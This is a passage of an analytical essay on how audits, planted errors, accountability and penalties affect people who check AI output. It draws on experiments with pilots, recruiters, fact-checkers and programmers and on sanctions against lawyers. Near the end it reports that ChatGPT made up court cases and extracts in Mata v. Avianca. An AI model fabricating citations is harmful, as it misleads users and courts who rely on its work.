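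The experiment compared the usual audit rate with a guaranteed audit, so it does not show what a 20% chance of an audit would have done. It also concerned theft rather than carelessness. Officials who overcharge for gravel know what they are doing and can stop when the risk rises, which is not true of someone who makes an honest mistake.

### Second readers

Having a colleague look at the same thing may work better against mistakes of that kind. *Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) describes a randomised trial among food inspectors in the Seattle area. For about four months, half of the staff regularly visited restaurants and other food businesses in pairs. Each inspector recorded health code violations separately, and the two then discussed any differences.

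Inspectors who looked at the same kitchen on the same day disagreed 60% of the time. The health department used these disagreements to identify confusing rules and write guidance on them. Ho then analysed more than 28,000 inspections that staff carried out alone. Inspectors in the peer-review group recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the others and became more consistent with one another.

This happened without the threat of a fine or a lawsuit. But the inspectors also attended weekly sessions about the difficult rules, so the trial cannot separate the effect of having a colleague watch from the effect of learning what to look for. Inspectors may have recorded more violations because they became stricter, more observant or both. The trial assigned inspectors to groups, and there were far fewer inspectors than inspections, so the 28,000 inspections are weaker evidence than a sample of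 that size would usually provide.

In Ho's design, the second inspector saw the kitchen, not just the first inspector's form. This matters for AI because two people who start from the same AI draft might agree because it misled them both. A second reader of an AI-drafted judgment would therefore need to begin with the evidence, which takes nearly as much work as deciding the case again. A court or firm could do that only for a sample of cases.

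### Planted threats in airport X-rays

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb in a real bag. To keep them attentive, many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software reveals the test when the screener reports the item, or shows them what they missed if they let the bag through. Supervisors can also see each screener's record.

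Laboratory research suggests why this should help. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) asked volunteers to look for targets such as weapons in images of luggage. Volunteers missed a far larger share of them when only 1% or 2% of bags contained one than when half did. Several attempts to fix this failed, but it helped to interrupt the search with short periods in which targets were common and volunteers found out at once whether they were right. They then missed fewer targets when targets became rare again.

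When weapons were rare, the volunteers became less willing to report them, though they could still recognise them. The same problem may affect people who check a very reliable AI system, and planted errors would address it directly. The drawback is that people who report more readily also raise more false alarms.

Laboratory results are weaker evidence than a field trial that showed the planted images to some screeners but not others. Screeners might also learn to recognise the planted images, perhaps because the software reuses them or they look slightly artificial. Their scores would then improve without making anyone safer.

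### Reviewing people who check AI output

The biggest practical difference between a challenge and a planted error is how much an overseer can learn from each. Suppose two overseers each review 2,000 AI drafts a year, ten of which contain an error. The first catches nine of the errors and the second catches six. If one missed error in sixteen leads to a penalty, as in the earlier example, the first overseer can expect a penalty about every 16 years and the second about every four. Neither the overseers nor their employer would learn much from penalties this rare.

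Now suppose the employer plants 50 errors a year. The first overseer misses about five and the second about 20. The difference is obvious within months, no client has been harmed, and both overseers have seen which errors they missed. A doctor learns about only one mistake from a malpractice suit, usually years later, when memory of the case has faded.

Planted errors also keep overseers motivated to check as the AI system improves, whereas penalties for missing real errors give them less reason to check as those errors become rarer. If an employer plants an error in 5% of drafts and always notices a miss, a check that costs the overseer $300 is worthwhile whenever missing a planted error costs them more than $6,000, even if the AI system itself never makes a mistake. An overseer could lose that much through a smaller bonus or a worse chance of promotion, without going to court.

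Other features of airport screening are harder to copy. A screener looks at each image for only a few seconds, and no one disputes that a gun is a threat. A fake citation is easy to plant in a brief, but a subtly mistaken reading of a contract is much harder to write, and two good lawyers might disagree about whether it was a mistake. If the planted errors were always fake citations, overseers would learn to look up the citations and skim the rest. The software must also remove every planted error before the work is sent out. An airport can remove a planted image as soon as the screener responds, but a lawyer may copy a planted sentence into another document before anyone reveals the test.

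Audits avoid these difficulties because the reviewer examines real work, but they need a record of how the overseer did it. PCAOB inspectors can check whether an auditor tested a control because professional standards require auditors to document their tests. Most lawyers and judges keep no record of which sources they opened. They could start to, but a duty to document every check could produce more paperwork than checking. Some auditors also claim that inspectors fault them for poor record-keeping when they had done the work.

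Client confidentiality would make it difficult for an outside inspector to choose a law firm's files at random to audit, and judges would have good reason to object if a government agency graded their drafts. Firms and courts would probably have to inspect themselves, as audit firms do, and keep the choice of files unpredictable. This would not work for lawyers who practice alone, because they have no colleague to read a sample of their work or plant an error in it.

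Medicine is better placed for later review because hospitals already keep the scan, the AI system's output and the radiologist's report, so a second radiologist can re-read the original image without consulting the first. Britain's breast screening programme also tests its readers on sets of cases with known answers. But the readers know they are being tested, so their scores reflect how well they can read a scan when they are trying. Measuring how hard they usually try would require hiding test cases among the day's ordinary scans.

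## Laboratory experiments on people who expect to be reviewed

In a laboratory, unlike in court, researchers can have people do the same task with and without a later review and compare how hard they try. Feess and Sarel (2018) ran such an experiment in *Judicial Effort and the Appeals System* to test whether appeals make judges work harder.

### Appeals that build on the first judge's work

The judge in Feess and Sarel's model suffers one loss if the final result is wrong and a further loss if a higher court reverses the ruling. Hübert's judge has the same two concerns but faces a different kind of appeals court, one that makes mistakes and so sometimes reverses a correct ruling. This court's accuracy can also depend on how well the trial judge did the job, for example because it relies on facts the trial judge established.

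If the judge cannot affect the chance of an appeal, the existence of appeals increases effort when

s × (a − p) + z × r > 0.

Here s is the judge's loss from a wrong final result, and z is the loss from a reversal. Extra effort by the trial judge improves the judge's own accuracy by p and the appeals court's by a, and lowers the chance that an appeal ends in reversal by r. If a is at least as large as p, no judge works less because of appeals. If a is smaller, a judge who cares about the result has a reason to leave some of the work to the appeals court, and only a strong enough dislike of reversal outweighs that reason.

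Their 2015 draft, *Judicial effort and the appeal system*, sets out a plan for testing this on about 150 students, though it says some details might change. A computer pairs each "judge" with someone who can take €2.40 that would otherwise go to charity. The computer then decides whether to punish that person, and is right half the time. The judge can pay €0.80 of their own money to raise the computer's accuracy to 70%. Judges earn nothing for a correct decision, so those who pay presumably care about getting it right. The instructions avoid words like "judge" and "court".

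Each judge decides whether to pay under three arrangements: no appeals, appeals in half of all cases, and appeals in half of all cases plus a €1 fine for being reversed. The appeal is always 70% accurate for some judges, while for others its accuracy rises to 90% if the judge pays. The table shows what follows from these numbers.

| Arrangement | Final result correct if the judge does not pay | Final result correct if the judge pays | Chance of reversal if the judge does not pay | Chance of reversal if the judge pays |
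|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 50% | 70% | none | none |
| Appeal always 70% accurate | 60% | 70% | 25% | 21% |
| Appeal accuracy rises from 70% to 90% | 60% | 80% | 25% | 17% |

When the appeal is always 70% accurate, paying raises the chance of a correct final result by 10 percentage points, compared with 20 without appeals. Appeals should then increase effort only if a reversal hurts the judge more than two and a half times as much as a wrong result. (In Hübert's model, a reversal only has to hurt as much as a wrong result, because the appeals court reverses only errors.) When the appeal becomes more accurate along with the judge, paying adds 20 points with or without appeals, so even a slight dislike of reversal should increase effort.

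The published results broadly support the model. Participants put in more effort when they stood to lose something from a reversal, when the appeal's accuracy depended on their effort, and when they cared more about a correct outcome.

The fine in the draft is too small to explain much by itself. Paying €0.80 would reduce the average fine by only 4 cents if the appeal's accuracy were fixed, or 8 cents if it rose. If the final experiment used similar amounts, some participants probably disliked being reversed regardless of the fine, or were already close to paying just to benefit the charity. The judges in Hamburg also seemed to react more strongly than their small risk of reversal would justify.

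Feess and Sarel apply the model to the difference between common-law and civil-law systems. In common-law countries such as the United States, appeals courts mostly accept the trial judge's findings of fact, so a careless trial judge makes the appeals court less accurate too. In civil-law countries such as Germany, an appeals court may examine the facts again, so the trial judge can more safely rely on it. By the same logic, a common-law judge who edits an AI draft has more reason to check its account of the evidence than its account of the law, because the appeals court will consider the law afresh.

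In the model, second readers who start from the original evidence also have a drawback. They are more likely to catch an error, so the first reader has less reason to be careful, unless being caught is unpleasant enough.

The experiment measures effort as a payment that always buys a more accurate result. This leaves out much of what makes checking hard, because a tired judge who decides to read an AI draft carefully may still miss an error.

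### Known and unknown audiences

Psychologists who study accountability often use no fines and only tell participants that they will have to explain their judgments to somebody. A review led by Aleksovska (2019) included 266 accountability experiments from 2016 or earlier. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran many of the early ones, told Beck (2017) that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good".

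In the standard survey of this research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) examine when accountability reduces biases, has no effect or makes them worse. According to Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability usually helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks.

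An earlier experiment shows why both conditions matter. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their answers to stay anonymous, while others expected to justify them to another participant who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Some people wrote down their thoughts before giving an opinion, and others did so afterwards.

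People who knew their audience's views shifted their own opinions towards them. People who did not know those views, and had not yet committed to a position, thought about the issues in a more complex way. For example, they might recognise both that some murders seem to deserve the death penalty and that courts sometimes convict the wrong person. People who had already committed to a position mostly looked for reasons they were right, especially if they expected to justify their opinion.

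The researchers had promised to keep the written thoughts confidential, so the added complexity was probably not just for show. But the questions were political and had no agreed answers. The experiment shows that people considered more sides of an issue, which is only part of an overseer's job. A lawyer could think hard about both sides of an argument and still not open the cases that the AI system cited.

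People's tendency to conform when they know their audience's views fits the Norwegian court records, in which trial judges moved towards the appeals court's view after a reversal. Conforming does no harm when the audience wants the right thing. Lawyers know that judges dislike fake citations, for example, and the easiest way to please them is to look the citations up. But an official whose manager mainly wants a short queue is under pressure to approve whatever the AI system recommends.

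People may also conform to what they think a reviewer believes about AI. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who answer to an outside party may consider how much that party values an algorithm's advice. If overseers expect a court or a patient's lawyer to trust the software more than them, accountability could make them less willing to overrule it.

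This kind of conformity also occurs among people at work. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, had staff from several advertising agencies join a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information.

The timing of the warning affects how people treat the evidence. Tetlock reports that people often criticise their own reasoning in advance if they learn, before seeing the evidence, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose opinions they don't know. In another of his experiments, accountable people paid more attention to all the evidence and were more willing to revise a first impression. This could help overseers who read an AI draft before the file, since the draft gives them their first impression.

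A complaint that arrives after the overseer has signed may have the opposite effect. Tetlock and colleagues describe an experiment by Fox and Staw in which people had to decide whether to keep funding a failing policy. They committed the most resources to it when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. A doctor sued over an AI-assisted diagnosis may likewise put more effort into defending it than into working out what went wrong.

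### Answering for the method or the result

Process accountability means answering for how one made a decision, and outcome accountability means answering for whether it turned out well. A law firm uses process accountability if it asks lawyers to show how they checked each citation, and outcome accountability if it disciplines them only when a citation is found to be fake.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) explains that process accountability usually works better than outcome accountability in the laboratory. It leads people to search for information more thoroughly, judge probabilities better and be less stubborn about failing projects. One explanation is that under outcome accountability, people are expected to be right but aren't told how. Another is that answering for results that depend partly on luck is stressful, and people think less flexibly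 under stress.

There are exceptions. In one experiment that Patil and colleagues describe, people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to follow a formula the researchers had given them, and looked for something better. Similarly, an overseer who answers only for errors might overrule the AI system too often, which would do harm if the system is usually better than the overseer. Outcome accountability can also work well over a longer period, as it did in a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But unlike forecasters, many overseers don't regularly find out whether they were right.

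Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory advantage of process accountability would carry over to real organisations. Participants in most of these experiments did not know which methods the evaluator approved of, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. Employees usually do know, because the organisation has written down its procedures. If a hospital gives radiologists a checklist for reviewing AI output, they may complete it and check nothing else.

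Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may also come from respectful treatment. People under process accountability typically expected an interview about their reasoning, which suggests that somebody values their opinion. Those under outcome accountability often got no interview, only a bonus for good results. Most real challenges are accusations, and even a request for reasons can sound like one if it says "justify" instead of "help us to understand".

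### Automation bias in simulated flights

In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues studied automation bias with a simple flight simulator. Unlike the experiments described so far, theirs involved a machine that gave advice. In one version, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students flew eight short flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered the red zone or the plane passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that signalled when to respond.

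Across 100 events, the aid failed to mention six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Although the students had learned beforehand that the instruments were always right and the aid was not, they followed an average of 3.9 of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

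The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. On average they thought it was about 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. They often failed to check it, whereas the deterrence model assumes that people check more when they believe errors are common. They were busy with the joystick, and the aid gave them an answer without their having to look. Even so, the aid helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who did not.

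Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability would help. Participants in simulated flights had to justify their strategies and results, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006). When they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, they missed fewer events that the aid had failed to report, followed fewer of its wrong instructions and performed better overall.

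This is the most direct evidence that expecting review can reduce automation bias. The students probably looked at their instruments more often. A little more attention was enough because a glance at a gauge takes a second and shows whether the automation is right. Checking whether an AI draft has misread a contract takes more effort, because the overseer has to read the contract.

Professional pilots responded differently. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on individual pilots from airline-type crews made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, whichever group they were in. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already answer for their flying every day, so an interview with a researcher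 may have added little to their sense of accountability. Lawyers and doctors, who also answer for their work, may be more like the pilots than the students.

### Later experiments with automated advice

Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability among people who supervise automation. One was the 2000 flight experiment. In the other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Accountability seems to have helped them cope with the less reliable aid. It might help less with a more reliable one, because there are fewer errors to catch.

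Wilkins noticed that an authority figure had been present in earlier experiments, and wondered whether people were simply obeying. In Wilkins's experiment, 40 people played a resource-sharing game with a computer agent, with no experimenter in charge. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in how much they shared with the agent, in their own scores and in the agent's scores. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the players who expected an interview shared more and took more time.

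The prospect of an interview changed what people did, but it did not clearly improve their combined scores with the agent or affect how demanding they found the task. Wilkins tested 11 measures on only 40 people, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

Reminding people of their responsibility may not be enough. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on an AI hiring tool in which telling users that the final decision was theirs did not help, but showing them ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score did. Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, an obligation, from accountability, a readiness to explain oneself to someone. The hiring result suggests that a notice that users are responsible for checking the output is a poor substitute for a person who will ask how they checked it.

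The older experiments are best treated as historical background, because their aids gave short instructions that people could check against a gauge, while a current AI system can produce a long draft with plausible reasons for each conclusion. An accountable overseer might read those reasons more closely, but might also repeat them in their own defence.

### Rare and delayed review

Participants in most of these experiments expected to explain themselves soon, whatever they decided. In the draft of Feess and Sarel's experiment, half of all cases go to appeal. If only one case in 20 did, and the appeal's accuracy were fixed, paying €0.80 would reduce the average fine by less than half a cent, so the appeal would give a careless judge little reason to work harder. Paying would also make a correct final result 19 percentage points more likely, compared with 20 points without appeals, so the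 appeal would give a conscientious judge little reason to relax.

Real challenges can have far worse consequences than an awkward interview, and this may partly make up for their rarity. A lawyer who risks suspension has more to fear than a student who has to explain a score. But the delay before a real challenge can reduce that fear. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last, since most of the experiments were short. The fear that Chinese doctors felt after a lawsuit against their hospital wore off fairly soon.

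The experiments therefore support routine questioning more than the threat of a lawsuit. A firm could pick a few signed drafts at random each week and ask each overseer, on the same day, to explain how they checked the AI system's work. Different colleagues would need to ask the questions, so that overseers could not learn what one person likes to hear. The experiments cannot show whether people would still check carefully after six months of this or would only become better at explaining.

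## Experiments on what makes people check an AI's work

In most accountability experiments, people only have to explain themselves. A real challenge usually also threatens them with a loss, and how much that loss matters depends on how often the AI system is wrong. Other experiments vary financial incentives and the quality of the AI, and some use current language models.

### Paying people to think for themselves

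Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start with a person who can accept an AI system's answer or work out their own, which takes effort. Someone who cares only about the payoff accepts the AI's answer when

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − (cost of effort ÷ stakes).

The stakes are the reward for a right answer plus the expected penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the stakes are 100, and an overseer working alone would be right 90% of the time but would give up 10 to avoid the effort. The overseer then accepts the answers of any system that is right at least 80% of the time, because working alone would gain them at most 10. A penalty that raises the stakes to 200 moves the cut-off to 85%, and one that raises them to 1,000 moves it to 89%. A bigger penalty therefore always helps in this model, but by less and less.

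Holstein and colleagues proposed paying people a bonus when they choose the correct answer themselves instead of accepting the AI's. They tested this on 180 online participants, split into three groups of 60. Each participant had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and a confidence rating, then either accepted the answer or chose a category themselves. Everyone received £1 and could earn up to £1.80 more.

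| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for a correct answer without accepting the AI's | none | 3p on every image | 6p, only where the AI's confidence was low |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Correct where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
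| Correct where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Correct where they are about equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

Both bonuses made people much less willing to accept the AI's answers, but overall accuracy hardly changed. With the fixed bonus, people rejected the AI's answer and then picked the same one 45% of the time, compared with 17% with no bonus. Some had presumably looked at the picture and agreed with the AI, but others wrote that they did it for the money. A law firm that rewarded lawyers for amending AI drafts could similarly expect many small wording changes.

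The targeted bonus did better, especially on images where people usually beat the AI. But it increased participants' mental load, which accounted for about a quarter of the drop in how many images they completed. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the fixed one. An employer who cares about output per hour might prefer not to pay a bonus for careful thought.

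The accuracy results are also less certain than they look. The targeted bonus improved overall accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. With groups of 60, a difference that small would ordinarily be indistinguishable from chance, and the very small p-values in the paper seem to depend on how it weights participants. Even the improvement from 49.9% to 57.3% is only a quarter of a standard deviation. The fall in acceptance, however, is so large that the weighting hardly matters.

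### Charging people for wrong answers

An overseer risks a sanction only if the result is wrong, so a bonus for working independently is not much like one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) came closer by charging people for mistakes. Its five experiments asked 3,132 people hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong, though some stronger models often answered all but the hardest correctly.

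In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. One experiment reminded them of this before every question, with these results:

| | No AI, no money at stake | AI available, no money at stake | AI available, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 28% | 11% | 16% |
| Questions declined | 32% | 2% | 8% |
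| Requests for AI advice, out of six | none | 5.3 | 4.5 |

The payments therefore made people a little warier of the AI, but restored less than a third of the accuracy they had lost from having access to it. In another experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, payments raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%.

The ten-cent penalty was far smaller than the $5,000 fine a lawyer risks, but it was certain and immediate, while the fine is uncertain and may come months later. The questions also offered little to check, since people mostly either remember a detail of a film or don't, so the experiments are better evidence of how readily people trust an answer than of how hard they look for errors.

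The penalty may have done so little because people were confident in their answers, and a penalty deters carelessness only if the person thinks they might be wrong. With money at stake, people who could ask the AI were nearly twice as confident in their answers as people who could not.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer and can be solved with a little careful thought. Their 1,372 participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give wrong answers on some puzzles. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. In another experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The chatbot's wrong answers still made them less accurate,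 although the payments and feedback may have weakened the effect. The puzzles need little specialist knowledge, so people probably made many of these mistakes because they didn't stop to think. But people with lower scores on reasoning tests also followed the chatbot more, so ability seems to have mattered too.

### When the AI system gets better

An older field experiment varied the quality of the AI. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and pick out the applicants who were good enough at mathematics. The applicants had taken an international skills test, so each judgement had a right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others got advice from a system that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them which. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.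 The first 12 applications were for practice.

Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% system spent about 10 seconds longer, while those with the 85% system took about as long as those without AI. Recruiters with the better AI therefore put in less effort than those with the worse one, but not clearly less than those with none. Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, and the number of clicks hardly differed between groups, so the extra 10 seconds may have gone into weighing the AI's advice rather than looking for more information.

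Dell'Acqua's model explains why this could happen. In it, a person makes an effort only when they doubt the AI's advice enough, and they doubt a more accurate system less often. If they would have caught some of that system's remaining errors, they can do worse with it than with a weaker one.

The evidence that this happened is weak. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from Dell'Acqua's tables that recruiters made the right decision about 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. The last two figures are too close to tell apart. The group with the weaker system did somewhat better on a scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, but the difference was only marginally significant. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time and effort. The recruiters also read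 slightly different descriptions of each system, such as "a few mistakes" or "some mistakes", so they may have been responding partly to the wording.

Collins also points out that recruiters using the 85%-accurate system would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. Instead, they overruled good advice often enough to lower their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Experienced recruiters did worse with the better systems than inexperienced ones did. A threat of punishment that made these recruiters more willing to overrule the AI could easily have led to worse decisions.

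Later research is consistent with the finding about effort but does not test it directly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." *Confirmation bias* (2025), which describes two studies of people judging AI output, concludes that it is hard to help judges who know that a system is usually but not always right.

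### Rare errors

When errors are rare, people become less willing to report them and miss a larger share, as the luggage-search experiments found.

This reluctance is partly reasonable. Suppose an odd-looking passage appears in 80% of AI drafts that contain an error and 10% of those that do not. If half of all drafts contain an error, a draft with an odd passage has an 89% chance of being wrong. If only 2% contain an error, the chance is 14%. An overseer who loses 10 by following up a suspicion and 50 by missing an error should follow up only if the chance is above 20%, so the odd passage is worth checking in the first case but not in the second.

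A penalty can counteract this. If it doubles the loss from a missed error to 100, the cut-off falls to 10% and the overseer follows up again, though six out of seven follow-ups find nothing. But the penalty may have little effect on an overseer who is so used to good drafts that they no longer notice an odd passage.

Dissanayake and colleagues provide some evidence from programming. They asked 36 people who knew Python to each complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it had a hidden fault but passed the automatic checks, and in the rest, it had a fault that made the checks fail. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

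Participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. They fixed 12 of the 24 that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. A single good result may have been enough to make them relax. But the one-in-11 figure comes from only six people, and participants caught hidden faults about as often before they had seen a visible failure (39%) as after (40%).

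Errors were not rare in any of these experiments. Two-thirds of the coding agent's first attempts were faulty, and even Dell'Acqua's better system was wrong 15% of the time. Someone whose AI system makes one mistake in 200 drafts has much less reason to stay alert, so people may catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work than they did in these experiments.

### Not trying and not being able to tell

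A penalty can make overseers try harder, but they still need to know where to look. Dissanayake and colleagues examined participants' messages to the agent, test runs and edits to find where each failed attempt to catch a hidden fault had gone wrong.

| What the participant did | Hidden faults left in the code |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way, such as asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
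| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Ran a test that exposed the fault, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault, but failed to fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the fault. A participant could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero, but they had to think of that test themselves.

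Only the six faults in the first row are clear cases of people not trying. People did try to catch the 14 faults in the last three rows, but failed. The 23 faults in the second row are hard to classify, because someone who types "check this" may be saving effort or may not know what else to ask. Even if a penalty had led participants to catch all 29 faults in the first two rows, a third of the missed faults would have remained, though working harder might have helped with some of those too.

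Skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants usually did not realize they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. The share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They went beyond the required checks about nine times in ten in both halves, so the improvement came from better checks. In the second half, their tests were more often relevant, and they recognised more of the faults that the tests exposed. Because everyone received it, it is unclear whether the feedback taught them what to look for or they improved with practice.

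*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested more directly whether extra effort is enough. Online workers judged whether sentences written by an AI system were factually accurate. They could search the web, and some also had help from an AI fact-checker. To compare payments, the study used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Some workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right.

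The bonus made workers slower but not clearly more accurate. Without AI help, their accuracy was 67.3% with no bonus and 68.9% with one, a difference that could easily be chance. On sentences the fact-checker had got wrong, their accuracy rose from 61% to 67%, so effort may have helped with some of the harder cases. But when workers could see the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, the bonus did not stop them from following the wrong ones. The 80% target for the bonus was well above the average score, and workers who expect to miss a target have little reason to try. But the workers slowed down, so many of them probably did try.

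Changing what the workers saw had more effect than paying them a bonus. When the fact-checker showed its search results and the most relevant quotations but no verdict, accuracy rose to 73.3% without any bonus. With no verdict to agree with, the workers had to judge the evidence themselves. The benefit disappeared as they gained practice, so this approach may be most useful for people new to a task.

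Other ways of presenting AI output have been less successful. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped them when the model was right, but not meaningfully when it was wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A tool like this could make checking faster, and so more worthwhile for an overseer who fears a penalty, without making it more accurate.

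An overseer who cannot tell good output from bad has few sensible ways to respond to a heavier penalty. They can stop using the AI system, pay someone more skilled to check its work, or sign off and hope it is correct. The first two may well protect clients and patients, so the penalty could still be useful. But doubling the fine does not make a beginner who signs off anyway more likely to find an error.

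### Time pressure and workload

Time pressure increases the burden of effort, because every minute spent on one draft is taken from another. In the example based on Holstein and colleagues' formula, the overseer accepted any system that was right at least 80% of the time. If a heavier workload doubled the burden of effort from 10 to 20, the cut-off would fall to 70%, and the stakes would have to double to bring it back to 80%.

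There is less experimental evidence on time pressure than on money. Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to make people rely more on a chatbot, and tested this in one of their three experiments. A correct chatbot offset some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while a faulty one made them less accurate with or without time pressure. People may therefore need more time to check carefully, but more time alone may not make them do it.

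In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the fault after they had found it. Still, an employer who allowed six minutes a task would leave people little time to find and fix such faults. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed also said they checked less when they were in a hurry or the task seemed unimportant.

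One way to save overseers' time is to show them only the output most likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues accepted their AI fact-checker's verdict whenever its confidence was high, and sent people the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences, or about 15%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% for the fact-checker alone to 89.3% when several people voted on each of those sentences, and to 91.3% when they could also see the evidence the fact-checker had found. The people checking also see errors more often this way, since the fact-checker was right about only 60.5% of the sentences they were sent. But the method depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. Nobody checks the wrong answers it gives with high confidence, and a lawyer or doctor who signs the finished work is responsible for those too.

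## The record of sanctions against lawyers for unchecked AI output

Lawyers have faced much larger penalties than the ten cents people were charged for a wrong answer in the film-question experiments. American courts have fined lawyers thousands of dollars for made-up citations since June 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan decided *Mata v. Avianca*.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz researched the reply with ChatGPT, which made up several of the cases in it. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without looking up the cases. Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find them, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Mata's lawyers filed extracts that ChatGPT had also made up.

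Castel wrote, "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). But the $5,000 penalty depended on a finding of bad faith. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, Castel based that finding on "acts of conscious avoidance" and on false statements to the court. The lawyers might have escaped a fine if they had admitted the mistake when Avianca first raised it.

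The story spread widely, but lawyers kept making the same mistake. Willison (2025), who writes about software, had hoped the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against it.

### Counting the decisions

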